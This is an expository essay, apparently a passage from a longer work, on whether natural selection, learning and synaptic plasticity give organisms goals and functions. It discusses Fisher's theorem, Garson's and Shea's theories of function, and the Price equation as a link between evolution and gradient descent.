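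Fisher's theorem is compatible with this, as George Price showed in 1972. Suppose hawks increase from 10 to 20 per cent of the population. At 10 per cent, hawks get 1.7 and doves 0.9, for an average of 0.98. If those payoffs stayed the same, having more hawks would raise the average to 1.06, which is the kind of change the theorem covers. But every animal now meets hawks more often, so the payoffs fall to 1.4 for hawks and 0.8 for doves, and the actual average is 0.92. Fisher classed this second change as a deterioration of the environment, although here the environment consists of the other animals.

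Price was disappointed that the theorem covers so little. Gardner thinks this narrow scope makes it valuable, because it isolates the part of evolution that produces adaptation and shows that organisms will look as if designed to maximise their own fitness. In the Hawk-Dove game, asking what would be best for each animal correctly predicts that hawks will spread, while asking what would be best for the population gives the wrong answer. To make sense of behaviour among relatives, such as egg-eating in honeybees, Gardner says the quantity to consider is inclusive fitness, which counts an animal's effects on its relatives' reproduction in proportion to how closely related they are.

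The biologist Alan Grafen has tried to prove that biologists are entitled to describe organisms as if they pursued goals. *A First Formal Link between the Price Equation and an Optimization Program* (Grafen 2002) connects the mathematics of how gene frequencies change with the mathematics of an agent who chooses, from a set of options, the one that maximizes some quantity. Roughly, every individual is doing the best it can if and only if there are no differences in fitness for selection to act on and no available alternative would spread.

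These results describe what a population of maximisers would be like, but don't show that real populations become like that, and genetics can prevent it. Where malaria is common, people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene variant are partly protected, while those with two copies have a serious disease. Suppose fitness is 1 for people with one copy, 0.9 for those with none and 0.1 for those with two. Selection then holds the variant at 10 per cent of all copies of the gene. With random mating, 81 per cent of babies have no copies of the variant, 18 per cent have one and 1 per cent have two. Even at this equilibrium, fewer than a fifth of people have the fittest combination, because two parents who both have it will often have children who don't.

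With these numbers, the population's average fitness is as high as it can be, although most individuals fall short of the best. In the Hawk-Dove population, by contrast, when half the animals are hawks, no individual could do better by changing its behaviour, but average fitness is well below its maximum. So "selection maximises fitness" can mean different things, and may be true in one sense but false in another. Birch (2017), in *Fitness Maximization*, distinguishes four such principles and argues that none entails any other. According to Wilson, Okasha concludes that no theory justifies a general claim that selection maximises fitness, and that biologists have to rely on evidence about particular cases.

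### Carrying out adaptations

Even an animal that did maximise its fitness could do so without wanting to. It exists because its ancestors reproduced, but that doesn't mean it is trying to reproduce. The psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argue that organisms carry out adaptations rather than pursue fitness. Selection favoured ways of behaving that led to more offspring in past conditions, and an animal can behave in those ways without representing offspring at all.

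A change in conditions can show which goal better describes an organism's behaviour. Sea turtles usually hatch at night and crawl towards the brightest part of the low horizon, which on a natural beach is over the sea. On a beach with hotels behind it, many crawl towards the lights and die. This looks like a mistake if we describe the hatchlings as trying to survive, but not if we describe them as heading for the light. The second description also lets us predict what hatchlings will do on a beach where nobody has watched them before.

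The goal of a behaviour may differ from its function. Larry Wright gave the example of plankton, which move up and down in the water each day. Their movements keep the light around them fairly constant, which one could confirm by moving a lamp. Wright thought the function was to maintain their oxygen supply. Okasha accepts the distinction but says the benefit is more likely to be avoiding predators. The plankton respond to light, but selection favoured the response because of something that usually went along with light.

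People can think about reproduction, and many want children, but they also want sex, food and company for their own sake. Someone who uses contraception may leave fewer descendants without having failed at what they were trying to do. Describing an organism as a fitness-maximiser therefore works best in conditions like those in which its behaviour evolved. In new conditions, it is safer to find out what the organism responds to. Similarly, a trained system may not want what its training rewarded.

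### A trap or a tool?

People find it hard not to see goals. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a circle moving in and around a rectangle, and asked them to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living beings, usually people, doing things like chasing each other or hiding.

Scientific training doesn't entirely remove the tendency to see purpose in nature. In *Professional Physical Scientists Display Tenacious Teleological Tendencies* (2013), Deborah Kelemen, Joshua Rottman and Rebecca Seston asked chemists, geoscientists and physicists at leading American universities to judge whether one-sentence explanations were true. Some of the sentences gave nature a purpose it doesn't have, for example that trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe. One group had 3.2 seconds for each sentence, and the other had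 no time limit. The hurried group accepted more of the false explanations. This suggests that such explanations come easily even to people who would reject them after some thought. It doesn't show that the scientists' considered views are biased, and a purposive explanation may be correct even if people are too ready to accept it.

Godfrey-Smith thinks the danger extends to considered views. In passages from a 2009 book quoted in Veit's *Agential thinking* (2021), he grants that thinking of evolution as a contest between agents can be helpful, but calls it "something of a trap". He says stories about agendas are so satisfying that people who have found one don't want to settle for an explanation without agendas. He borrows the phrase "Darwinian paranoia" for the habit of seeing reasons and plots behind every evolutionary outcome. Dennett complained that the book gave no examples of biologists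 whom this habit had misled.

Veit tries to supply some. The bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* normally floats as single cells, but in a beaker of broth, mutants soon appear that make a kind of glue. These cells stick together in a mat at the surface, where there is plenty of oxygen. Then other mutants appear that live in the mat without making glue. They multiply faster, and eventually the mat falls apart. Biologists called these cells "cheats" and saw them as a problem that any group of cooperating cells had to solve. In 2010, Paul Rainey and Benjamin Kerr suggested that the cheats might instead be how a mat reproduces, since they can leave and found new mats. Katrin Hammerschmidt and colleagues tested this in 2014 and found that groups whose life cycle included the cheats became fitter than groups that had to get rid of them.

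Veit thinks the word "cheat" made this possibility harder to see. That is plausible, and the biologist Corina Tarnita recommends the terms "producers" and "non-producers" instead. But the case is weaker evidence against thinking in terms of agents generally. Rainey and Kerr had the idea even though they used the word "cheat" themselves, and their idea is easy to describe in terms of agents, by saying that the mat uses the cheats to reproduce.

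Gardner (2019) argues in *The agent concept is a scientific tool* that we should judge the concept by the predictions it helps biologists make. Scientists often ascribe features to things that don't have them, as when models of rabbit populations allow for fractions of a rabbit. A biologist who wants to know the best form of a trait has to say whom it would be best for, and in what respect, which means specifying an agent and a goal. The biologist can do this without assuming that the trait has reached its best form. Gardner adds that people are much better at solving some logical problems when these involve agents with goals. Veit fairly replies that biologists' fondness for the method doesn't prove that it is useful. However, it has clearly worked in some cases.

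In 1967, William Hamilton explained why some small wasps have so few sons. Several females may lay their eggs in the same place, and their sons mate only with females that hatch there. If a female lays alone, her sons compete only with one another to mate with their sisters, so a few sons are enough. If other females lay there too, she does better with more sons, who can also mate with the others' daughters. In Hamilton's simplest model, the best proportion of sons with n mothers is (n − 1)/2n, which is 25 per cent for two mothers and 45 per cent for ten. Biologists have since found that the proportion of sons rises in roughly this way in many species of wasp.

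This supports using the agent as a tool, but not the stronger view, held by some biologists and philosophers, that organisms have a kind of agency that neither physiology nor natural selection can explain. *Biological agency* argues that this view is theoretically unsound and unsupported by current biology. The wasps don't need such a power. A female can lay the right proportion of sons by responding to simple signs that others have been there, such as the eggs they left, without knowing the formula or wanting grandchildren.

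## Does learning give parts of the brain new functions?

Unlike the egg-laying behavior of Hamilton's wasps, the human brain circuit for reading can't have come from natural selection, because writing is too recent. Garson (2012) adds in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain* that being able to read doesn't seem to increase fitness.

Yet the circuit seems to have a function. In people who read English, it responds differently to strings of letters that follow English spelling rules, and neuroscientists tend to say that it is for recognising written words. If functions come only from natural selection, as many defenders of selected effects have assumed, the circuit can't have this function, so a stroke can't make it fail at it. Some patients who lose the ability to read can still recognise objects and faces quite well, which makes it harder to say that the damaged circuit is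 failing at some older job, such as recognising shapes.

Millikan's answer is what she calls a derived function. Suppose a chameleon sits on a background new to its species and turns a colour that no chameleon has turned before. The colour still has the function of hiding the animal, because the skin mechanism that produced it has the function of producing colours that hide. The reading circuit could likewise get its function from whatever evolved mechanism produced it. Garson objects that it isn't obvious which mechanism this is. It might be one for recognising shapes, for communicating, or for tracking regularities in the surroundings, and each would give the circuit a different function. This is a real difficulty, but functions that come directly from natural selection can be just as hard to identify, as with the frog's detector.

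### Outlasting the alternatives

Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, argues that learning can give functions directly. On this theory, a trait's function is whatever activity helped to bring about "its bearer's differential reproduction, or differential retention, within a population". "Differential" means that the bearer reproduced or lasted better than the alternatives did. The selected-effects theory already covered reproduction, and Garson adds retention, so something can gain a function by outlasting the alternatives even if it never copies itself. Elsewhere in the article, Garson writes "its" instead of "its bearer's", which suits the brain better because when one synapse outlasts another, the synapse itself is what lasts.

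Garson argues that anyone who accepts the older theory should accept this one. A history of outlasting rivals can separate functions from accidents, explain why a trait is there and allow for a trait failing to perform its function just as well as natural selection can, so he sees no principled reason to require copying. The argument won't persuade, and isn't meant to persuade, people who think a part's function depends on what it does now.

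Trial-and-error learning is the most familiar candidate. Kingsbury's *Learning and Selection* (2008) describes a pigeon in a box with a button that releases food. At first the pigeon scratches the floor, pecks at various things and occasionally hits the button. Over time it pecks the button more and does the other things less. Millikan treats each peck as a copy of earlier ones, but Kingsbury notes that one peck doesn't obviously cause the next. Both may come from a lasting state of the pigeon, just as two red blood cells come from the same marrow without one being a copy of the other. Garson's theory avoids this problem because we can say that the tendency to peck the button has outlasted the tendency to scratch the floor.

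Kingsbury's larger complaint is that a lot of learning isn't like this. Someone who reads that Paris is the capital of France may believe it at once, without considering another city. Infants can tell colours apart at four months, before anyone could reward them for doing it correctly. Learning to read is a mixture, because children guess at words and find out whether they were right, but teachers also tell them which sounds the letters stand for.

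A learned function doesn't have to benefit the learner. Some addictive drugs cause brain cells to release much more dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from rewards, than food or sex does. This strengthens the habit of taking the drug at the expense of other habits. Garson accepts that releasing dopamine is therefore a function of drug-taking. The claim is only that this effect explains why the habit became stronger than others.

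### Competition between synapses

The best-known evidence that synapses compete comes from experiments on kittens. In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel kept one eye of each kitten closed for its first few months of life, then recorded from single cells in the visual cortex. In a normal cat, about 80 per cent of these cells respond to both eyes. In the deprived kittens, the vast majority responded only to the eye that had been open, even after the other was uncovered.

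The closed eye's connections seem to have failed because the open eye's were active, not simply from disuse. Kittens that spent those months in the dark, and so used neither eye, had about as many cells that responded to both eyes as normal kittens. In 1993 Antonella Antonini and Michael Stryker found that within six or seven days of closing an eye, the nerve fibres that carry its signals into the cortex were shorter and had fewer branches than those of the open eye.

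The synapses may be competing for a growth factor, a chemical that the receiving cell makes and synapses need to survive. Normally, the inputs from the two eyes separate into alternating stripes in the cortex. When researchers infused extra growth factor, the stripes didn't form, as if the synapses no longer had to compete. When they took the growth factor away, the inputs from both eyes decayed.

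Muscles allow a more direct test. In a newborn rat, several nerve cells connect to each muscle fibre, but two weeks later only one does. Which one remains might be fixed in advance, left to chance, or decided by competition between the nerve fibres. Turney and Lichtman (2012) tested this in *Reversing the Outcome of Synapse Elimination at Developing Neuromuscular Junctions In Vivo* by removing the nerve fibre that seemed to be winning. Robinson (2012) explains in *Axons Compete for Neuromuscular Junctions* that they used a laser, and that the apparent loser then won. This is strong evidence that its fate was not already settled. It is less clear how winners drive out losers. *Activity-dependent synaptic competition and dendrite pruning in developing mitral cells* (2025) discusses the hypothesis that winners send losers a "punishment" signal.

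Garson says that a surviving synapse in the kitten's cortex has the function of carrying visual information to the rest of the brain, because that is why it survived. This doesn't quite follow from his definition. A synapse probably survives by being active at the right times or by taking up more growth factor, and it could do either without carrying useful information. Stimulating the closed eye's nerve with an electrode might have saved some of that eye's synapses, even though the kitten would have seen nothing through that eye. On a strict reading of the definition, the function of the surviving synapses is to be active or to take up growth factor, and helping the kitten to see is a further effect that usually accompanies this.

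Garson and Papineau, in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, describe a kind of competition that depends more closely on what is useful. Suppose a rat enters a new place where red things are edible and blue things are not. One of its brain cells responds to red and another to blue, and both connect to a third cell that makes the rat feed. The rat gets food only when the red cell starts the feeding, so the red cell's synapse with the third cell survives and the blue cell's disappears. The surviving synapse then has the function of making the rat feed, because it survived by doing so.

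Dopamine may be the link between the food reward and the strengthening of the synapse. Certain midbrain cells release it when a reward is unexpected, and one plausible idea is that this strengthens the synapses that had just helped produce the rewarded behaviour. This would be a good model for the parts of learning to read that depend on getting words right. Garson thinks there is some evidence that competition between neural structures produces the reading circuit, but nobody has observed synapses competing while a child learns to read.

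### Do hard rocks have functions?

Kingsbury imagines a beach covered with rocks, some harder than others. Waves wear the soft ones into sand first, so hardness helps a rock last longer. If helping something outlast the alternatives were enough to give a feature a function, the function of the rocks' hardness would be to resist the waves. Kingsbury thinks the hardness plainly has no function. She concludes that functions require repeated copying, in which later things have a feature because it helped earlier ones make copies.

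Garson replies that the rocks are not a population. The members of a population affect one another's chances of surviving or reproducing, but how fast one rock wears away has no effect on the others. Two synapses on the same muscle fibre compete, since usually only one can stay.

Garson acknowledges a drawback of this definition of a population. Suppose two strains of bacteria live in a tube with unlimited food, and one divides faster. Most biologists would say that natural selection favours the faster strain, but since neither strain affects the other, they are not one population in Garson's sense. On his theory, whatever makes the faster strain divide faster does not gain a function by doing so.

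Neander raised a harder case, in which the rocks do affect one another because they lie in a pile and the hard ones grind down the soft ones as the waves move them. Garson answers with a measure called linkage, which he borrows from the philosopher John Matthewson. Linkage is the number of pairs that affect each other divided by the number of possible pairs. Ten rocks stacked in rows of four, three, two and one have 18 touching pairs out of a possible 45, so their linkage is 0.4. Garson suggests that a population might need a linkage above 0.5, or that being a population is a matter of degree. Synapses that compete for one muscle fibre have a linkage close to 1, because the success of one means the failure of all the others.

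The measure gives the wrong answer for smaller piles. If three rocks all touch one another and a fourth rests on all three, all six pairs are touching and the linkage is 1. Two rocks that grind against each other also have a linkage of 1. We can't exclude these groups just for being small, because the simplest case of competition that Garson and Papineau describe involves only two synapses.

Garson and Papineau also reply that natural selection can build on its earlier results, which is how it produced the eye, while wearing away softer rocks leads to nothing further. Competition in the brain can build on its earlier results too. In zebrafish, for example, a nerve fibre that wins a place in the visual part of the brain can send out new branches and compete again. But they admit that the nerve fibre that wins at a muscle fibre doesn't usually do this, and they still want its synapse to have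 a function. So they can't require every function to come from a process that builds on its earlier results.

Garson says his theory is only about biology, which excludes every pile of rocks. But this restriction also suggests that outlasting rivals is only part of what gives a synapse its function. Unlike a rock, a synapse is part of an animal, and what it does can help or harm that animal.

### Building without competition

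Neuroscientists disagree about how much learning involves competition. Under the rule Donald Hebb proposed in 1949, a connection gets stronger when one cell repeatedly helps make another fire, and no other connection has to get weaker. Dale Purves and others argue that activity mostly guides the brain to build the connections it needs, and that the brain doesn't have to make a surplus and then discard it. They point out that the number of synapses in the human brain rises between birth and puberty. If the brain made all its spare synapses early and then only pruned them, the number should fall. Defenders of neural selection reply that growth and pruning alternate, so the total can rise even if synapses often compete.

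Francis Crick complained that almost any theory of how synapses change could be called a theory of selection, since some synapses always get stronger while others get weaker. Garson answers with an example in which cell A connects to cell C, and cell B to cell D. A and C often fire together, so their synapse strengthens, while B and D don't, so theirs weakens. Because neither synapse affects the other, Garson would call this construction, not selection.

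The distinction is harder to make in real cells. Many computer models of plasticity hold the total strength of a cell's incoming synapses constant. If four synapses have strengths of 2, 3, 3 and 2, and Hebb's rule raises the first to 4, the other three must lose 2 between them. Hebb's rule is unchanged, but the fixed total makes the synapses compete. The kittens also showed both processes at once. The closed eye's nerve fibres shrank, while the open eye's grew longer and had more branches than a normal kitten's.

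On Garson's theory, construction (guided growth) can strengthen existing functions but can't create new ones. Suppose two people read equally well, but one person's reading circuit developed mainly through competition between synapses and the other's mainly through construction. If strokes later damage both circuits in the same way, the theory seems to imply that only the first circuit is failing to perform its function of recognising words. It is hard to believe that a doctor would need to know how a circuit developed before deciding whether something had gone wrong with it.

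Garson and Papineau deal with such cases by accepting Millikan's derived functions alongside their own. When a dog repeatedly hears a bell before it gets food, the cells that respond to the bell become connected to those that respond to food, whatever effects this has. Garson and Papineau say that the new connection gets its function from the evolved mechanism that forms such associations. Both reading circuits could get a function this way. This seems sensible, but it brings back Garson's own question about which mechanism gives the reading circuit its function.

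### Behaviour that its consequences keep going

The philosopher Nicholas Shea doesn't require competition between parts. He starts with what a whole animal or other system does, and asks whether the results have helped to keep it doing the same thing. An outcome is a "stabilised function" of a system if producing it has systematically had at least one of these effects:

- It contributed directly to the evolutionary success of systems that produce it.
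- It contributed, through learning from feedback, to the system's tendency to produce it.
- It contributed directly to the survival of the organism that produces it.

To explain mental representation, Shea adds that the outcome must be robust, meaning that the system produces it in response to different inputs and in a range of conditions that could have interfered. People who put on goggles that shift everything they see 15 degrees to the left at first miss a target they try to touch. After some practice they can touch it again, even if it moves while they are reaching. Touching the target is therefore robust, and feedback from earlier attempts has stabilised it.

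Reading fits this account well. A practised reader recognises the same word in different typefaces, in poor light and in other people's handwriting. Corrections from teachers, and later the pleasure of following a story, help maintain the ability. So reading correctly is a function of the person, and we can explain the circuit's job by what it contributes to reading, whether or not its synapses competed. Someone who can no longer read after a stroke still has the history of learning that made reading a function, so their inability to read counts as a failure.

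The account also excludes the rocks, which neither learn nor reproduce and are not organisms. Shea's definition is just a list of the processes that count, so this exclusion may look too convenient. He groups these processes because in nature they tend to occur together with robust behaviour, so recognising one of these features helps scientists predict the others. He doesn't offer the list as a general theory of biological function.

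Survival is the most doubtful item on the list. A bacterium that survives by turning away from a poison is more likely to turn away again, but also more likely to do everything else it does. An abstract from a 2026 college symposium, *Teleosemantics and Pluralism about Functions*, argues that survival therefore can't set a standard for success, since a standard requires a process that favours some outcomes over others. Shea acknowledges that survival differs in this way, and partly allows for this by counting only outcomes that contribute to survival directly. The case of reading doesn't depend on survival, because feedback favours right answers over wrong ones.

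### When does a loss explain learning?

Feedback can make a behaviour more successful even when no one can say exactly what counts as success. Many neuroscientists try to be more precise by treating plasticity as a process that lowers a loss, as training does in an artificial network. Bredenberg and Savin (2023), in *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity*, call such models normative. Normative models are meant to explain why changes in synapses are useful, while other models describe how synapses change or which chemicals are involved.

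Anyone proposing such a model first has to show that the changes in the synapses lower the loss. For small changes, we can check this by multiplying the change in each synapse by the slope of the loss for that synapse and adding up the results, which must give a negative total. Suppose the slopes are 2 for one synapse and −1 for another, so strengthening the first raises the loss and strengthening the second lowers it. If a learning rule weakens both by 0.1, the total is 2 × (−0.1) + (−1) × (−0.1) = −0.1. The loss falls even though the rule changed the second synapse in the wrong direction, so a brain can lower a loss without following gradient descent exactly.

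But the same change also lowers other losses. If a different loss had slopes of 1 and 3, weakening both synapses by 0.1 would lower it by about 0.4. Bredenberg and Savin point out that any change that lowers one loss also lowers infinitely many similar ones. Choosing a single loss from this family, they write, "reflects the predilections of the theorist, not the system".

Their most important warning is that we can always find a loss that fits. For example, we could define the brain's objective as behaving exactly as it does. The brain would then meet its objective perfectly whatever happened, and the model would neither simplify the observations nor predict new ones. Even a damaged reading circuit would be doing what it should. An objective can also be too simple. An early model showed how plasticity could pick out the main ways in which a cell's inputs vary together, but this doesn't explain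 why some visual cells respond to particular kinds of object. Bredenberg and Savin therefore judge an objective by how simple it is and how much it explains.

Bredenberg and Savin also ask whether a brain could carry out the learning that a model describes. A synapse can respond only to signals that reach it, and the model shouldn't rely on wiring that the brain is known not to have. The learning should work despite delays between an action and its result, happen while the animal is acting if that is when real animals learn, and still work in large networks. REINFORCE, a well-known method, uses a single reward signal that every synapse could plausibly receive. It meets many of these requirements, but becomes much less effective as the number of neurons grows. A good model should also make predictions that experiments could disprove. They think few existing models do well on all these points.

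Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, also grant that many processes can be viewed as optimisation, including the motion of objects under physical laws. They make the stronger claim that brains have mechanisms for specifying particular losses and for adjusting each neuron according to its contribution to the result. If this is true, something in the brain must carry information about the loss, which makes the loss more than a convenient description.

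### Do individual neurons get their own error signals?

Artificial networks are usually trained by giving each unit its own correction. A choir of a thousand people could improve by trying small changes and hearing only whether the whole chord sounded better or worse, but very slowly. They would learn much faster if each singer heard whether their own note was too high or too low. For a long time it was unclear whether anything similar to these individual corrections happens in the cortex, partly because researchers rarely know how a particular neuron ought to change.

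Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* by deciding themselves how the neurons should change. They chose two groups of four or five neurons in a mouse's cortex and connected their activity to a display. To get a reward, the mouse had to make one group more active relative to the other. The two groups were intermixed, so a signal spread evenly through the area would have reached both equally.

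The researchers recorded from each neuron's cell body and from its outermost dendrites, the branches that receive much of the feedback from elsewhere in the brain. They found signals related to reward and error whose direction depended on the neuron's group. These signals also predicted how the neuron's activity would change as the mouse learned, and disrupting them impaired learning. This is the best evidence so far that teaching signals in the cortex can differ from one neuron to the next. It doesn't show that the brain calculates gradients as software does, or that such teaching signals work across many areas at once.

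An exact gradient may not be necessary. *'Backpropagation and the brain' realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (2026) presents a model in which separate neurons carry the errors, and notes that learning depends more on the sign of the error signals than on their size. If every synapse changes in the right direction, the total in Bredenberg and Savin's test must be negative. The model predicts that adding noise to the error neurons should disrupt learning much more than adding it to the neurons that represent the world. This prediction would help distinguish the model from those in which dendrites compute the errors. According to the paper, those dendritic models have not yet been well tested as an account of how several cortical areas learn together.

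Other recent experiments fit the idea of individual error signals but don't establish it. *Distributed representations of temporally accumulated reward prediction errors in the mouse cortex* (2025) reports that as mice learn, neurons in several cortical areas come to respond to differences between expected and actual rewards. Some respond to a single error and others to errors added up over several trials. So information about errors is widespread in the cortex, but every neuron that receives it could still be getting the same information.

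In *Functional reorganization of motor cortex connectivity during learning* (2026), a single neuron in a mouse's motor cortex controlled how fast a water spout moved towards the mouse. Over 78 sessions with ten mice, performance typically improved within the first 40 trials, or about seven minutes. The mice could have tried out patterns of activity they already used for other movements and repeated those that happened to include the right neuron. That may be why they learned so quickly, since finding one neuron among millions by trial and error would be expected to take much longer.

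Theories of function also differ over the neuron that moves the spout. The experimenters made the neuron control the spout, but the mouse learned to use it. On Shea's account, bringing the spout closer can become a function of the mouse after a few minutes of feedback, and the neuron contributes to that function. Garson would also want to know whether the neuron's connections, or the mouse's tendency to activate it, had outcompeted others.

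## Are selection, plasticity and gradient descent mathematically the same?

Shea groups natural selection with learning from feedback because both can make a system keep doing what has worked. Gradient descent seems to have a similar effect on a network. One equation can describe all three, but it can also describe many changes nobody would call learning, so it doesn't show that they are the same process.

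### Splitting a change into two parts

George Price, who later clarified Fisher's theorem, published his equation in 1970. It concerns the average value of a trait, such as beak length, in a population of several types. Suppose a type makes up a fraction q of the population and has trait value z. Its relative fitness, w, is its average number of offspring per member divided by the average for the whole population, so w averages 1. In the next generation the type's fraction is qw. If its offspring differ from their parents by Δz, their trait value is z + Δz.

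The old average is the sum of qz over all the types, and the new average is the sum of qw(z + Δz). Subtracting the old from the new gives:

change in average z = sum of q(w − 1)z + sum of qwΔz

Because w averages 1, the first sum is the covariance of fitness and the trait, which is positive when individuals with higher trait values tend to leave more offspring. The second sum is the average of w × Δz over the original population, which statisticians write with an E. So the Price equation is:

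change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

The first part is the change that comes from some types leaving more offspring than others, and the second is the change that comes from offspring differing from their parents.

Suppose two equally common types of bird have beaks 1 and 3 centimetres long, and relative fitnesses of 0.8 and 1.2. The average beak length is 2 centimetres. In the next generation the types make up 40 and 60 per cent of the population, so if offspring have the same beaks as their parents, the average is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2. The types differ from the average beak length by −1 and 1, and from the average fitness by −0.2 and 0.2, so the covariance is 0.5 × (−1)(−0.2) + 0.5 × (1)(0.2) = 0.2, which equals the rise in the average. If the long-beaked birds had offspring with beaks of only 2.9 centimetres, the second part would be 0.5 × 1.2 × (−0.1) = −0.06, and the average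 would rise by 0.14.

A covariance is also a slope multiplied by a variance. Fitness rises by 0.4 over 2 centimetres, a slope of 0.2 per centimetre. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 1. The average beak therefore grows by 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. Now suppose a program has a single parameter, set at 2, and its performance rises by 0.2 for each unit added to the parameter. With a step size of 1, a gradient step adds 1 × 0.2 and moves the parameter to 2.2. (This program climbs a measure of performance, while training usually lowers a loss, but the difference is only one of sign.)

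So the variance acts as the step size. If the beaks were 1.9 and 2.1 centimetres long and the slope was still 0.2, the variance would be 0.01 and the average would rise by only 0.002. Unlike a step size, which an engineer can choose, the variance depends on which birds are in the population. Once every bird has a 3-centimetre beak, selection can't lengthen beaks further until a mutation produces a longer one, whereas the program would keep going as long as the slope was positive.

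The Price equation also applies to Kingsbury's beach. If hard rocks outlast soft ones, the average hardness of the remaining rocks rises by the covariance between hardness and survival. The derivation used only fractions and averages, so it doesn't depend on whether anything reproduces, competes or learns.

### One formula for many algorithms

Starting from the Price equation, Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law*, arrives at one formula for natural selection and most common learning algorithms:

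change = Mf + b + noise

The force, f, is usually the slope of performance with respect to each trait or parameter. The metric, M, scales the step, possibly by different amounts in different directions. The bias, b, covers changes that don't come directly from the current slope, and the noise averages to zero. In the beak example, f is 0.2, M is 1, and the other terms are zero.

The table shows what fills each place for natural selection and three algorithms, with a plasticity rule added for comparison.

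| Process | Metric (M) | Force (f) | Bias (b) | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Variances and covariances of the traits | Slope of relative fitness on each trait | Differences between parents and offspring | Chance in survival and reproduction |
| Newton's method | Inverse of the curvature | Slope at the current point | None | None |
| Stochastic gradient descent | A fixed step size | Slope at the current point | None | Error from using a sample of the data |
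| Adam | A step size for each parameter, smaller where recent slopes were large | Slope at the current point | Momentum from earlier slopes | Error from using a sample of the data |
| Error-driven plasticity | A learning rate | Error × activity of the sending cell | None | Random variation in the synapses |

Newton's method uses the curvature of a surface as well as its slope. In the earlier example of gradient descent, the loss was (x − 3)², and one step from x = 1 reached 1.4. At x = 1 the slope is −4 and the curvature, which is the rate at which the slope changes, is 2. Newton's method divides the slope by the curvature, so it moves x by 4 ÷ 2 = 2, to the lowest point at 3. Real losses have more complicated shapes, so one step usually doesn't reach the lowest point, and a large network has far too many curvatures to calculate them all.

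Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train large networks, estimates the slope from a small random batch of the data at each step. This takes less computation than using all the data, and the noise in the estimates can help the network escape a poor solution. Adam, a popular refinement, uses a running average of past slopes, so parameters tend to keep moving in the same direction. It also divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its slopes. If one parameter's slopes are steadily around 100 and another's around 1, Adam moves both by about the same amount.

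Some plasticity rules fit the formula just as easily. Suppose a cell adds up its inputs, each multiplied by the strength of its synapse. The inputs are 1 and 2 and both strengths are 0.5, so the output is 1.5. If the right output is 2, the error is 0.5. An error-driven rule changes each strength by a learning rate, say 0.1, times the error times the input. The strengths rise by 0.05 and 0.1, the output becomes 0.55 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.75, and the error halves. Gradient descent would make exactly the same changes if the loss were half the squared error. The calculation assumes that each synapse receives the error, which is what the experiments on teaching signals in mice were meant to establish.

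Hebb's rule can also follow a gradient, even though it has no error term. For the same simple cell, strengthening each synapse in proportion to input times output is gradient ascent on half the square of the output. But it would be odd to say that a cell performs better just because it is more active. As Bredenberg and Savin warned, one can find an objective for almost any change after the fact.

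Frank writes that the law is "not an empirical hypothesis but rather a universal mathematical structure". No observation could count against it, because any change can be assigned to one of its terms. If a child's synapses changed at random, the change would go into the noise term, and if a programmer typed in new parameters by hand, it would go into the bias term. Fitting the law is therefore no evidence that a process learns. The law becomes testable only when someone specifies its terms in advance, for example by saying that the force on a certain synapse is the slope of a certain loss.

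The formula is still useful for comparing processes. Frank points out that selection and Newton's method both multiply a slope by something that rescales it, and treats the two as mathematically analogous. However, Newton's method calculates the curvature, while a population's variation comes from its past and needn't match any curvature. Otwinowski and LaMont (2019), in *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection*, describe conditions under which the variation comes to match the curvature of fitness. Traits must follow a bell curve, and fitness must fall with the square of the distance from its peak. Suppose fitness is −(x − 3)² and a population starts with an average of 1 and a variance of 1. Their formula puts the average at about 2.33 after one unit of time and 2.90 after ten. It approaches 3, which Newton's method would reach in one step. A real population may not get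 that far, because selection uses up variation, and the bell curve stops describing the population well when only a few variants remain.

### Climbing in a curved space

The Price equation compares one generation with the next. Biologists often use the replicator equation to describe change from moment to moment. If each type grows at a rate f, its fitness, then its share of the population, p, changes like this:

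rate of change of p = p × (f − average f)

A type becomes more common if its fitness is above average and rarer if it is below. Suppose two equally common types have fitnesses of 0.8 and 1.2. Their average is 1, so their shares of the population change at rates of −0.1 and 0.1. If the fitnesses stay fixed, average fitness rises at a rate of 0.1 × 1.2 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.04, which equals the variance in fitness. This equality is the simplest case of Fisher's theorem.

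Selection with fixed fitnesses raises average fitness, but it isn't gradient ascent in the ordinary sense. Suppose three types have fitnesses of 1, 1 and 4, and the third is absent. Following the ordinary gradient would increase the third type's share, because that would raise the average fastest. Selection can't do this, because no individuals of that type exist to reproduce.

Selection does follow the steepest path if we measure distance using the Fisher geometry, in which the squared length of a small change is the sum, over all the types, of (change in share)² ÷ share. The same change in share therefore counts for more when a type is rare. With two types, raising one from 1 to 2 per cent is about five times as long a step as raising it from 50 to 51 per cent.

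The steepest path follows the changes in share that raise average fitness the most for a given length in the Fisher geometry. At the best choice, no transfer of share from one type to another can bring a further gain, so f minus a term proportional to (change ÷ p) must be the same for every type. Each change is then proportional to p × (f − some constant), and since the changes add up to zero, the constant must be average fitness. The result is the replicator equation. Natural-gradient training methods also use the Fisher geometry, but ordinary gradient descent treats parameter space as flat.

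When fitnesses depend on the make-up of the population, average fitness can fall, as it did when hawks spread among doves. Baez (2021) proves in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* that even then, the square of the speed at which the shares change, measured in the Fisher geometry, always equals the variance in fitness. In the example with two types, the squared speed is 0.1² ÷ 0.5 + 0.1² ÷ 0.5 = 0.04, which matches the variance. So differences in fitness always change the shares, even when average fitness doesn't rise.

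Baez's theorem holds well beyond biology. It applies to almost any set of positive quantities whose rates of change depend only on their present values, such as the amounts of several chemicals in a reacting mixture. This is because one can define the "fitness" of each quantity as its growth rate divided by its size. Like the Price equation, the theorem can't be used to determine whether the things it describes have been selected for anything.

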